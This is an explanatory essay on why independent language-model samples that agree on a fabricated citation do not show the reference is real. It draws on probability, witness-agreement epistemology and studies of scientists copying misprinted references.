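# When independent samples agree on a fabricated reference: what the agreement reveals

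## What it means for samples to be independent and to agree

A fabricated reference, also called a ghost, phantom or hallucinated reference, is a reference to a work that does not exist. People produced them long before computers could write, usually out of carelessness, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce them in bulk. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references matched no real work.

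Several answers from one model can all cite the same non-existent article, and so can papers by authors who have never met. People ordinarily treat agreement as confirmation, so a repeated fabrication is more persuasive than a single one.

In this invented example, a librarian wants an article on how historians use lighthouse keepers' logbooks to reconstruct past fog. She asks a language model, with web search switched off, and gets "Fog and the Keeper's Log: Coastal Visibility, 1850–1910", by H. Lindqvist, published in 2009 in a geography journal she knows. She then opens four new sessions and pastes in the same request. All five runs return the same title. The journal is real, but it never published the article, and no Lindqvist has written on the subject. The agreement between the five answers is no coincidence, but a gap in the catalogue, which the librarian suspects, is only one possible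 explanation.

### How a model writes a reference

A model working without search generates references token by token rather than looking them up. Tokens are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. According to Xu and colleagues, the model fabricates a reference this way by combining a research field's high-probability surnames, conference names and technical terms in the rigid format that references follow.

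The probability of a whole title is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a title has twelve tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the title appears in about 54% of samples. If each has a probability of 0.996, it appears in about 95%. So a title can be almost certain to appear even if no document has ever had it, as long as one continuation is nearly certain at every step.

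Temperature is a setting that changes the tokens' probabilities before the software picks one. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged and temperature 0.5 shifts them to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks the likelier token. Five identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore mostly a product of the setting, because a continuation that the model slightly favours appears as regularly as one it overwhelmingly favours. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used temperature 1 when they wanted several answers to compare, and temperature 0 when they wanted only the model's top answer.

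According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible response, so the probability of a given title is an average over all the lines of reasoning that might precede it. Some newer models also give users less control over sampling. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as removed for that model, and a user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from GPT-5 nano, which accepts only the default temperature of 1. These models still have a distribution over answers, but users cannot reshape it.

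A sample is one answer drawn from this distribution. Two samples are independent when learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Fresh runs of the same prompt are independent because no information passes between them. The same prompt, model version and settings give the same distribution each time, apart from small rounding effects.

This independence is easy to lose without noticing. If the librarian had asked her question five times in one conversation, the model would have generated each later answer from a text that already contained the earlier ones. By default, the GPT-5.6 models also carry over available hidden reasoning from earlier turns, according to OpenAI's documentation. Independence is also lost when someone reads off a model's provisional answer at several points along one chain of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that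 such readings share most of their history. If they match, one line of reasoning has kept its answer without confirmation from a second.

### Five draws from one source

The librarian did everything properly, and her five runs are independent draws, but they are not independent sources. Someone who draws five balls from an urn learns more about that urn and nothing about any other. Everything the model learned in training, including its mistakes, was in the distribution before the first run, so the five answers have a common source, meaning a single origin from which several agreeing reports derive. The familiar probability argument about witnesses who tell the same story requires that each witness had their own access to the event.

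In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much the two kinds of independence can differ. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its draws share, and a remainder specific to that draw. Within a question, the remainders were nearly uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032), as independent sampling implies. Across questions, though, the errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because both draws included the same average error.

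A standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), converts that correlation, ρ, into the number of independent draws that N draws are equivalent to. Thirty draws from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent draws. The librarian's five would be equivalent to 1.08 if references behaved like numerical estimates, though that assumption is too rough to justify the second decimal. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas draws without the shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Using different models helps only a little, because their draws still correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty of them equivalent to 1.65 independent draws. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know what causes the correlation. Similar training text would produce it, and so would questions that mislead everybody.

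The same thing happens with facts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a check on trivia questions in which three additional runs unanimously repeated four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and two of eight from Claude Sonnet. The counts are tiny, but they show that resampling can change the wording of an answer without correcting the misconception. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that grade other models' work and finds that graders from different companies are about as correlated as graders from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant when every vote was counted as an independent observation, but not when the analysis accounted for correlation between votes on the same example.

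### Collision probability

If the model gives the fog article with probability 0.6 on each run, five independent runs will all return it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). If the probability is 0.95, all five will return it about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.774).

| Probability of the title | Two runs both give it | Five runs all give it | Ten runs all give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
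| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

These figures concern one title named in advance. The collision probability is the chance that two draws from one distribution give the same item, whichever item it is. If item i has probability pᵢ, both draws give it with probability pᵢ², so the collision probability is the sum of these squares, C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ⋯. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) defines it this way for distributions over words. Skórski (2026), in *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy*, gives the general version for d draws, where each probability is raised to the power d.

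Because the collision probability sums the squares of the titles' probabilities, the most probable title accounts for a disproportionate share of it. If the fog article has probability 0.6 and forty other titles have 0.01 each, the forty together contribute only 0.004 of the 0.364 collision probability. If one other title had the entire remaining 0.4 instead, the chance of five matching answers would rise only from 7.8% to 8.8%.

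The librarian cannot see the probabilities, so she has to infer them from the runs. With ten runs, she could count matching pairs. If one title appears six times, another twice and two others once each, then 15 + 1 of the 45 possible pairs match, and 16/45, or 0.36, is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability. The statistician Edward Simpson published this method in 1949. With only five runs, all giving the same title, she can still put a rough lower bound on that title's probability. If it were below 0.55, five matching runs would occur less than about 5% of the time. Her result is also about ten times likelier if the probability is 0.95 than if it is 0.6, so it favours a strongly preferred title without excluding a moderately preferred one.

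This arithmetic does not depend on whether the article exists. Five samples will agree on an invented title as often as on a real one if the model gives each with probability 0.95.

### Same title, same field, same meaning

Agreement means that two or more answers give the same item, and the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as the same. For example, in an experiment for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0. The answers should have been identical, but they came in 80 versions because the load on a server changes how it groups its calculations, which changes the rounding. All thousand were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

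Two of these answers picked at random have the same wording 98% of the time at the point where the answers first diverge. Their complete texts match less than 8% of the time, since the most common version occurred only 78 times. Their sentences about his birth never conflict in meaning, because Queens is part of New York City.

Exact agreement on the title is the strictest of the usual criteria for agreement between references. Other fields are much easier to match. If a model picks the year evenly from the last ten, two runs will give the same year one time in ten by chance. A fabricated reference can also contain real fields. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references that pair a real journal with a title it never published, or recombine surnames from the research area into author lists that belong to no paper. Five samples may then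 agree on author, journal and year, each of which passes a check on its own, even though no two samples give the same title.

To judge whether samples agree in meaning, someone must decide which differences to ignore, and ignoring more of them can only raise the collision probability. Suppose a model gives one invented title in two wordings, each with probability 0.3, and a different title with probability 0.4. The collision probability is 0.34 if only exact matches count, and 0.52 if the two wordings count as one title. Xu and colleagues accept a title as matching a catalogue entry if the letter-by-letter similarity exceeds 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Agrawal and colleagues found string matching too inaccurate for lists of authors and had a language model rate the overlap from 0 to 100%. Some generated titles are near-paraphrases of real ones, and a lenient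 enough rule will count such a title as the real work. The model may in fact have given a distorted reference, which is a reference to a real work with a wrong title, author, year or page.

### What people conclude from agreement

The weakest conclusion from five matching answers is that the output is stable for that prompt, model and settings, and the five runs are enough to support it. Xu and colleagues measure stability as one minus the ratio of distinct titles to total titles produced. The librarian's result scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the highest score possible with five titles. Because this maximum depends on the number of titles, stability scores are comparable only between experiments of similar size.

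A stronger conclusion is that the whole reference, and not just its parts, was in the training text and that the model stored it. Xu and colleagues find that real references recur more than fabricated ones, and infer that the model recalls papers that are strongly encoded in its memory. This is plausible as an account of averages over thousands of references, but it is weak for a single title, because a fabricated title would also recur if the model were confident of twelve tokens in a row. Better evidence would be agreement, across separate sessions, on details that the title does not give away. Agrawal and colleagues test for this by asking indirect questions, such as who wrote the work, instead of asking whether it exists.

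The claim that the item is real is stronger still, and it does not follow from the item being stored. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish text that is grounded in the training data from text that is correct. Their example is the belief that people use only 10% of their brains, which is widespread in print but false. Xu and colleagues warn that future models may likewise learn fabricated references from the published papers that contain them. The only way to settle whether the librarian's article exists is to find the article itself or check the journal's own volume.

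Agreement is still evidence that a reference is real, though the strength of that evidence varies. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that repeated references are real far more often than one-off ones. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on hard examination questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the answers that GPT-4.1 gave in at least 80% of its samples were wrong 48% of the time. In all six of Ding's conditions, agreement tracked correctness more closely on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. One likely reason is that samples can easily agree on a wrong answer when there are only four options. Titles also have a vast number of possible answers, so a match is less likely to be luck, but it can still come from a shared mistake.

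Whether the model is being truthful, meaning that it says what it takes to be true, is a separate question from those on this scale. (Some researchers call this property honesty and reserve "truthful" for statements that match the facts.) A model can be truthful and wrong if it repeats an error that all its other answers support, and it can also give a real title as a pure guess. Here, a model "takes" a claim to be true if its answers to other questions consistently support the claim, or if researchers can read the claim from its internal states. Evidence about truthfulness has to come from those answers or states. Repeating the original question cannot supply it, especially when the prompt rules out admitting ignorance. The prompt that Xu and colleagues used for their benchmark demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list. A model that follows such an instruction will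 produce titles whether or not it has any to recall, so producing the same title five times is no sign that it takes the title to be real.

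## Witnesses who tell the same story

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that agreement can make a claim credible in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined several unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story. Each report alone may barely confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Lewis thought the agreement could still make it highly probable, because a false witness has so many false stories to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his comparison with a very large lot of marbles, only one of which is white. Two liars who happen to tell the same story are like two draws that both produce the white marble. Truthful witnesses can agree without such a coincidence because there is only one true story to tell.

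Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must report independently. Otherwise, unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson (2002) quotes this remark in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* and agrees that the idea is absurd. Each report also needs some credibility of its own, however slight. Lewis was applying the argument to memory, and he held that memories that fit together can support one another only if remembering an event is already slight evidence that it happened. The events of a novel also fit together, but that is no reason to think they happened.

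### What each report does to the odds

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, makes the argument exact. Suppose that exactly one of m + 1 items is true, and that each is equally likely to be the true one before anyone speaks. Each witness names the true item with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the m wrong items at random. A witness therefore names item x with probability r if x is true, and with probability (1 − r)/m if x is wrong.

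The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that x is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds on x start at 1/m. Each report that names x multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities above:

L = r ÷ [(1 − r)/m] = rm/(1 − r)

With r = 0.3 and m = 1,000, L is about 429. One report raises the odds from 0.001 to 0.43, or a probability of 30%. A second raises the odds to 184, or a probability of 99.5%. So two witnesses who are each wrong seven times in ten are almost certainly right when they agree. Counting cases gives the same answer, because both witnesses are right 9% of the time (0.3²) and agree on an error only 0.049% of the time (0.7²/1,000).

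Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, derive a general formula for n fully agreeing witnesses, which reproduces the 99.5%. To measure a witness's reliability, they divide the chance of making the report if it is false by the chance of making it if it is true, then subtract the result from one. On that measure, the witness who is wrong 70% of the time scores 0.998 out of 1, because the witness seldom makes any particular mistake.

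That is why the number of possible errors matters. With nine wrong items instead of a thousand, two agreeing reports are true only 62% of the time. The claim starts out a hundred times more probable than it would be with a thousand wrong items, but it ends up less credible. Another chapter by Bovens and Hartmann, *Testimony* (2003), discusses this effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose the witnesses never meet, but half of all their mistakes fall on one tempting item. The chance that two wrong witnesses pick the same error (the collision probability of the wrong answers) rises from 0.1% to about 25%. Someone who hears them agree but doesn't know which item is the tempting one should be only 42% confident that their answer is right. Lewis's comparison to a large lot of marbles holds only if no false story is much more tempting than the others.

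### Independent given what?

Multiplying the odds by L once for each report is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent. That is, once we know whether x is true, learning what one witness said does not change the probabilities for what another will say. Olsson defends this as the right meaning of "independent" in Lewis's argument and distinguishes it from the stricter demand that the reports have no statistical connection.

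In his example, Peter says that a robbery suspect called Robert is a professional criminal, and Helen says that Robert has a gun. Although they have never spoken to each other, Peter's report makes Helen's more likely, because it raises the probability that Robert is a criminal and therefore that he owns a gun. The reports are connected only through the facts. In the model with a thousand wrong items, the chance that a given witness names x rises from about 0.1% to about 9% once another witness has named it. Reports with no connection of this kind would be useless, since witnesses who respond to the same event ought to agree more often than chance.

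Lewis himself required only that one report should not make another more likely if the claim is false. He said nothing about the case where the claim is true. Olsson considers this requirement too weak.

### Can worthless reports add up?

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour accepted Lewis's demand for independence but rejected the demand for initial credibility. He was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on a foundation such as experience. If agreement could turn worthless reports into good evidence, beliefs with no support of their own could support one another. BonJour argued that enough agreement between independent witnesses would eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the witnesses were "known to be habitual liars" (quoted in Roche, *Coherentism, Truth,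 and Witness Agreement*).

Michael Huemer published a disproof in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended it to reports with different contents. Suppose a report has no credibility, meaning that hearing it doesn't change the probability of x. By Bayes' rule, the witness must then be as likely to name x when it is false as when it is true, so L = 1. Because the reports are conditionally independent, we multiply by L once for each report, and the product is still 1, so even twenty such witnesses leave the probability of x unchanged.

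In the model above, L equals 1 when r = 1/(m + 1), the success rate of blind guessing. With a thousand wrong items, that rate is about 0.1%. A witness who does better has some credibility in Lewis's sense, and one who does worse makes x less probable by naming it.

Roche thinks that Lewis and BonJour may not have disagreed. He imagines a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. On Roche's reading, BonJour would say that a report has no credibility if its content is 50% likely to be true given the report, and negative credibility if the figure is lower. But a report that raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, and a second such report raises the probability to 90%. Even if witnesses are right only one time in five, agreement between two of them raises the probability to 36%, and agreement among six raises it to 94%. This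 is because these "habitual liars" still name the culprit more often than they name any particular innocent person. If they lied every time, their agreement would prove the suspect innocent.

This also explains why the disproof can seem wrong. People naturally assume that each witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar, which makes twenty matching accusations look overwhelming. Roche reports Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji's reply that this assumption already gives the witnesses considerable credibility. With ten suspects, a witness whose accusation provides no evidence must be nine times as likely to be a consistent liar as a consistent truth-teller.

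Huemer later withdrew his objection, and he explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* He had assumed conditional independence to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but he came to think that this assumption excludes too much. For a second report to add anything to the first, the second witness only has to be more likely to agree with the first if x is true than if x is false. Under this weaker condition, two reports can confirm x together even if neither does alone.

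Such cases exist, but they are strange. Suppose that if x is true, the two witnesses either both assert it or both stay silent, with equal probability. If x is false, exactly one of them, chosen at random, asserts it. One assertion alone is then no evidence for x, while two together prove it. But joint silence also proves x. Huemer assumes that coherentists would not want silence to count as evidence, so he proposes a different definition, on which a report lacks credibility if it does not change the probability of x when the other witness fails to support it. This definition is consistent, but accepting it means conceding most of what Lewis wanted. On it, a first report does raise the probability of x before anyone hears the second witness, because the second may still agree.

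BonJour has since become a foundationalist, as Roche notes. Lewis's position holds up better, though he overstated it. He claimed that we don't need to know how credible the reports are initially, as long as they have some credibility. Olsson objects that the degree of agreement alone cannot determine the probability that the reports are true. If two witnesses agree perfectly and there are a thousand possible wrong answers, their shared answer is true 99.5% of the time when each witness is right 30% of the time, but only 9% of the time when each is right 1% of the time. With four witnesses who are each right 1% of the time, the figure rises to 91%, so Lewis was right about cases with enough witnesses.

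### When the witnesses may have a common source

So far the witnesses have been independent by assumption, and in practice that is one of the things in doubt. Let c be the probability that all the reports have a common source, for example a newspaper article that every witness has read, and suppose that this source is right as often as a single witness would be, with probability r. Reports from a common source always agree. Independent reports agree if all n witnesses are right, with probability rⁿ, or if they all pick the same error, with probability (1 − r)ⁿ/mⁿ⁻¹. The probability that an item is true, given that n reports agree on it, is therefore

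[cr + (1 − c)rⁿ] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ/mⁿ⁻¹)]

If r = 0.3, m = 1,000 and c = 0.2, the numerator for two reports is 0.06 + 0.072 = 0.132 and the denominator is 0.272, so the probability is 48%. For three reports it is 0.0816/0.2216, or 37%.

| Agreeing reports | True, if certainly independent | True, if c = 0.01 | True, if c = 0.2 | Chance of a common source, if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
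| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 92% | 48% | 73% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 81% | 37% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 44% | 31% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 30% | 30% | over 99.9% |

Confidence falls because witnesses this unreliable should rarely agree, even on the truth. Two independent witnesses are both right 9% of the time, three are all right 2.7% of the time, and ten almost never are. Witnesses with a common source always agree. Each further match therefore makes independence about 3.3 times less likely relative to a common source. Once a common source is nearly certain, ten reports are no better evidence than one, and the probability that the story is true settles at r, the reliability of a single report. Even a 1% initial chance of a common source is enough to bring it there by the tenth report.

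If the third witness names a different item, the three cannot all have the same source, and the item the other two named is true with a probability of 99.2%, compared with 37% when all three reports match. This difference depends on assuming that either all the reports have a common source or none do. If two of the witnesses might have copied from each other while the third worked alone, the third's disagreement would be only weak evidence that they hadn't.

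*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses several problems with this structure. In one, archaeologists find a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of all pots come from makers who added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls with each further positive result, eventually back to 50%, because a pot that never tests negative probably came from one of those makers.

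The 50% is the share of British pots among the contaminated ones. If 80% of them were British, the probability would settle at 80%. In the same way, the witnesses' 30% is the reliability of their common source, and a more reliable newspaper would give a higher limit.

Gunn and colleagues take their error rates for police line-ups from experiments in which people watched a simulated crime. Witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present, and an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues also assume a small chance that the line-up is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is this biased, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten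 unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. If all of them found the defendant guilty, he went free. The reason they quote from the Talmud is procedural, since the court had to postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Their statistical defence of the rule is modern, but the arithmetic supports it. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt after 23 unanimous identifications is barely above 50%. With the lower error rates measured for juries and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, it is about 59%, still far too low to justify an execution.

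### One model, sampled without end

The librarian who received the same fog article five times does not have to estimate c, because all five answers came from one model and a common source is certain.

Jurors who hear the same evidence are in a similar position. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority verdict becomes practically certain to be correct as the jury grows, if the jurors are competent and vote independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that such independence requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that all the jurors observed. A larger jury can therefore show more precisely which verdict the evidence favours, but if the evidence is misleading, additional competent jurors will be misled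 too.

For repeated samples, the latest common cause is the model's distribution over answers to the prompt. The samples are independent given that distribution, as the previous section described, but not given whether the article exists, which is what the librarian cares about. Once the distribution is known, whether the article exists doesn't change the probability that the next run will return it, so a further report doesn't meet Huemer's condition for adding anything.

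*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the corresponding result for majority votes. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model assigns to it. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right answer goes to zero. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) likewise notes that when the consensus is wrong, the measured agreement is just the probability of one wrong answer.

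With unlimited sampling, the librarian would therefore learn a single number, the probability p that the model produces the fog article. If she has no other evidence, her confidence that the article exists should equal the share of real works among the titles the model produces with that probability. With limited runs she knows p only roughly, so her confidence should be an average of those shares over the values of p that are consistent with her results, and it can't exceed the highest of those shares.

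Suppose the titles the model gives when asked once fall into three groups: 40% are real titles that it would repeat in 95% of runs, 20% are invented titles that it would also repeat in 95% of runs, and 40% are invented titles that it would repeat in only 5% of runs.

| Matching samples | Probability that the title is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 67% |
| Any larger number | 67% |

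The second sample is useful because it removes most of the casual guesses. After the third sample, almost all the remaining titles are ones the model repeats reliably, and one in three of those is invented. More samples can't separate the invented titles from the real ones, because both recur equally often. Unlike in the witness example, confidence doesn't fall here, because the librarian had no hope of independent confirmation to begin with.

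We can find the ceiling only by checking answers against the world. Ding's results put it at 52% for the science answers that GPT-4.1 repeated in at least 80% of its samples. Even a million more samples confirming that an answer belongs to this group would not raise the ceiling.

The ceiling would be much higher if a model's errors scattered as widely as Lewis's false stories. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* calculates how much agreement guarantees a correct answer, given how widely the errors scatter. If no wrong answer takes more than half of the probability that goes to wrong answers, none can appear in more than half of the samples, so an answer that does must be correct. If the limit is a third, agreement above a third is enough. The paper then measures the scatter on problems with known solutions where the model's most common answer was wrong. The threshold based on the median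 case is between 67% and 75%, depending on the model. In about half of the cases, the errors were at least as concentrated as the median, so a wrong answer could pass that threshold.

Letting a model reason before it answers makes the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) changes only whether a model generates a chain of reasoning first, and finds that its errors become more concentrated when it does. The paper also tests seven ways of weighting each sample's vote by the model's confidence. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was a statistically reliable improvement on simply counting the votes.

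## One misprint repeated in 78 citations

When several people give the same wrong answer, either they happened to make the same mistake or their answers have a common source. In 2002, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used this reasoning to estimate how often scientists copy a reference from another paper's list instead of taking it from the work itself.

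Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example in *Read before you cite!* was a famous 1973 physics paper by J. Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless, which starts on page 1181 of volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*. By late 2002, the citation database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) listed about 4,300 citations of it. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 196 with a misprint in the volume, page or year. These are distorted references, since the paper is real. They contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. In a mailing-list message also titled *Read before you cite!*, Stegmann (2002) identified that misprint as page 118, which is 1181 without its last digit.

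### Could 78 people make the same slip?

Simkin and Roychowdhury initially estimated the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's four-digit page error at 1 in 10,000. The 196 misprinted citations form 19,110 pairs, so at that rate we should expect about two to match. The 78 citations with page 118 form 3,003 matching pairs.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is too low because it treats every four-digit number as an equally likely misprint. Only 36 numbers differ from 1181 in exactly one digit, and the most common misprint, 118, isn't one of them because it is missing a digit. Simkin and Roychowdhury later answered critics with a more realistic calculation in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints in their data are a single wrong digit, a missing or extra digit, or two adjacent digits swapped. More than fifty such slips are possible in a typical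 reference. If page 118 were one of fifty equally likely slips, it would account for about four of the 196 misprints. For coincidence to explain all 78, this one slip would have to make up 40% of the mistakes people make with this reference.

They call that extremely unlikely, but they never measured how often people make each kind of slip. Losing the last digit of a page number is an easy mistake, so the 78 matches alone don't rule out coincidence. But Simkin and Roychowdhury studied citations of twelve well-known physics papers, and in every case they found far fewer distinct misprints than misprinted citations. Coincidence could explain this only if nearly every paper had a few slips of its own that many people made independently.

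### The copying model

The quickest estimate of how many people copied needs only two numbers: T, the total number of misprinted citations, and D, the number of distinct misprints. Someone must have been the first to make each distinct misprint, so 45 of the citations introduced one and the other 151 repeated one already in print. Simkin and Roychowdhury presume the 45 innocent, meaning that they treat them as having consulted the original. The proportion of citers who did so, R, is then

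R ≈ D/T = 45/196 = 0.23

(Xu and colleagues' stability score is one minus such a ratio.)

The presumption of innocence is doubtful, because someone who copies a reference can also mistype it. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) explains why the ratio is still about right. People who copy a reference without checking it can't tell whether it contains a misprint, so a misprinted reference is as likely to be copied as a correct one. Each distinct misprint was copied an average of 3.4 times (151/45), counting copies of copies. Each reference taken from the original should therefore also have led to about 3.4 copies, which makes one reference in every 4.4, or 23%, an original.

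If the 45 people who originated misprints consulted the paper no more often than anyone else, only about ten of them did so. Those ten are 5% of the 196 people with a misprinted citation, so on this reasoning about 95% of the misprinted citations came from people who had not taken the reference from the paper. Muir (2002) reported in the *New Scientist* article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* that at least 77% of them came from people who had not read the paper.

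The full model adds one citation at a time:

1. A new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work, or in the work itself.
2. With probability R, the citer takes the details from the original. Otherwise the citer copies them from the paper where they found the reference.
3. In either case, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M.

Suppose N citations exist so far and T of them contain misprints. The next citer can add to T by making a new misprint, with probability M, or by faithfully copying an old one, with probability (1 − R)(1 − M)T/N. On average, then, each new citation increases T by

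M + (1 − R)(1 − M)T/N

Once the proportion of misprinted citations has settled down, each new citation must also increase T by T/N on average. Setting the two expressions equal gives

T/N = M ÷ (R + M − RM)

Each citation introduces a new distinct misprint with probability M, so D = NM. Replacing M with D/N and solving for R gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, this is 0.23 × 4,105/4,256, or 0.22. It is slightly lower than D/T because some people who copied the reference also introduced a new misprint, which hides their copying.

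The model also explains how one misprint can become so common. A misprint already in ten papers is ten times as likely to be copied next as a misprint in only one, so a misprint that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The model predicts a power law, with a few very common misprints and many that appear once. The fit is imperfect, because in two of the four cases that Simkin and Roychowdhury plot, the slope of the distribution would imply a negative value of R, which is impossible. They respond that the slope barely depends on R when R is small, and they rely on the totals instead.

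### From 11% to 58%

The corrected estimates for the twelve papers range from 11% to 58%. These five include both extremes:

| Cited paper | Citations | With misprints | Distinct misprints | D/T | Corrected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988 | 1,348 | 78 | 27 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
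| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987 | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

People who cited Feigenbaum were not necessarily five times as careful as people who cited Wilson, because a misprint that catches on early can greatly increase T without changing D. Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated the model a million times for each of ten values of R and found that R = 0.2 is compatible with all twelve papers. Even for Wilson's paper, which had 263 misprinted citations, about 5% of the simulations with R = 0.2 produced at least that many. Assuming that R is the same for all twelve, they estimate it at 18%, with a 95% probability that it is below 34%.

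The formula also assumes that misprints have had time to build up. The first citation was presumably correct, and allowing for this lowers the estimate for Kosterlitz and Thouless from 0.22 to 0.17. With the same adjustment, the model gives a D/T of about 0.12 for a paper with this many citations and distinct misprints even if nobody consulted the original. This minimum falls as citations accumulate, so Simkin and Roychowdhury warn that a naive use of the ratio can make the most cited papers look the least read.

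Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss two older studies that found very different amounts of copying. Robert Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Only 34 of them, or 23%, repeated the book's error. Hoerman and Nowicke looked at a passage that one paper had quoted with three distortions. They found seven later papers that quoted the same passage, and six repeated all three distortions. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest that many people in Broadus's sample copied both references from a third paper that had the title right. That may be true, but they offer no direct evidence.

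### Does copying mean not reading?

*New Scientist* said that most scientists don't bother to read the papers they cite. *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, called this a fallacy. The blogger had often read a paper one day and looked up its publication details elsewhere on another, so a typo in the reference would not show that the blogger had never read the paper.

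Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated this objection. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing one from the original, so someone with the paper at hand had little reason to copy. They added that someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. They later conceded that it "cannot be rigorously proved" that copiers did not read the paper, but they appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of assuming no more than necessary, and continued to call everyone who copies a reference a "non-reader".

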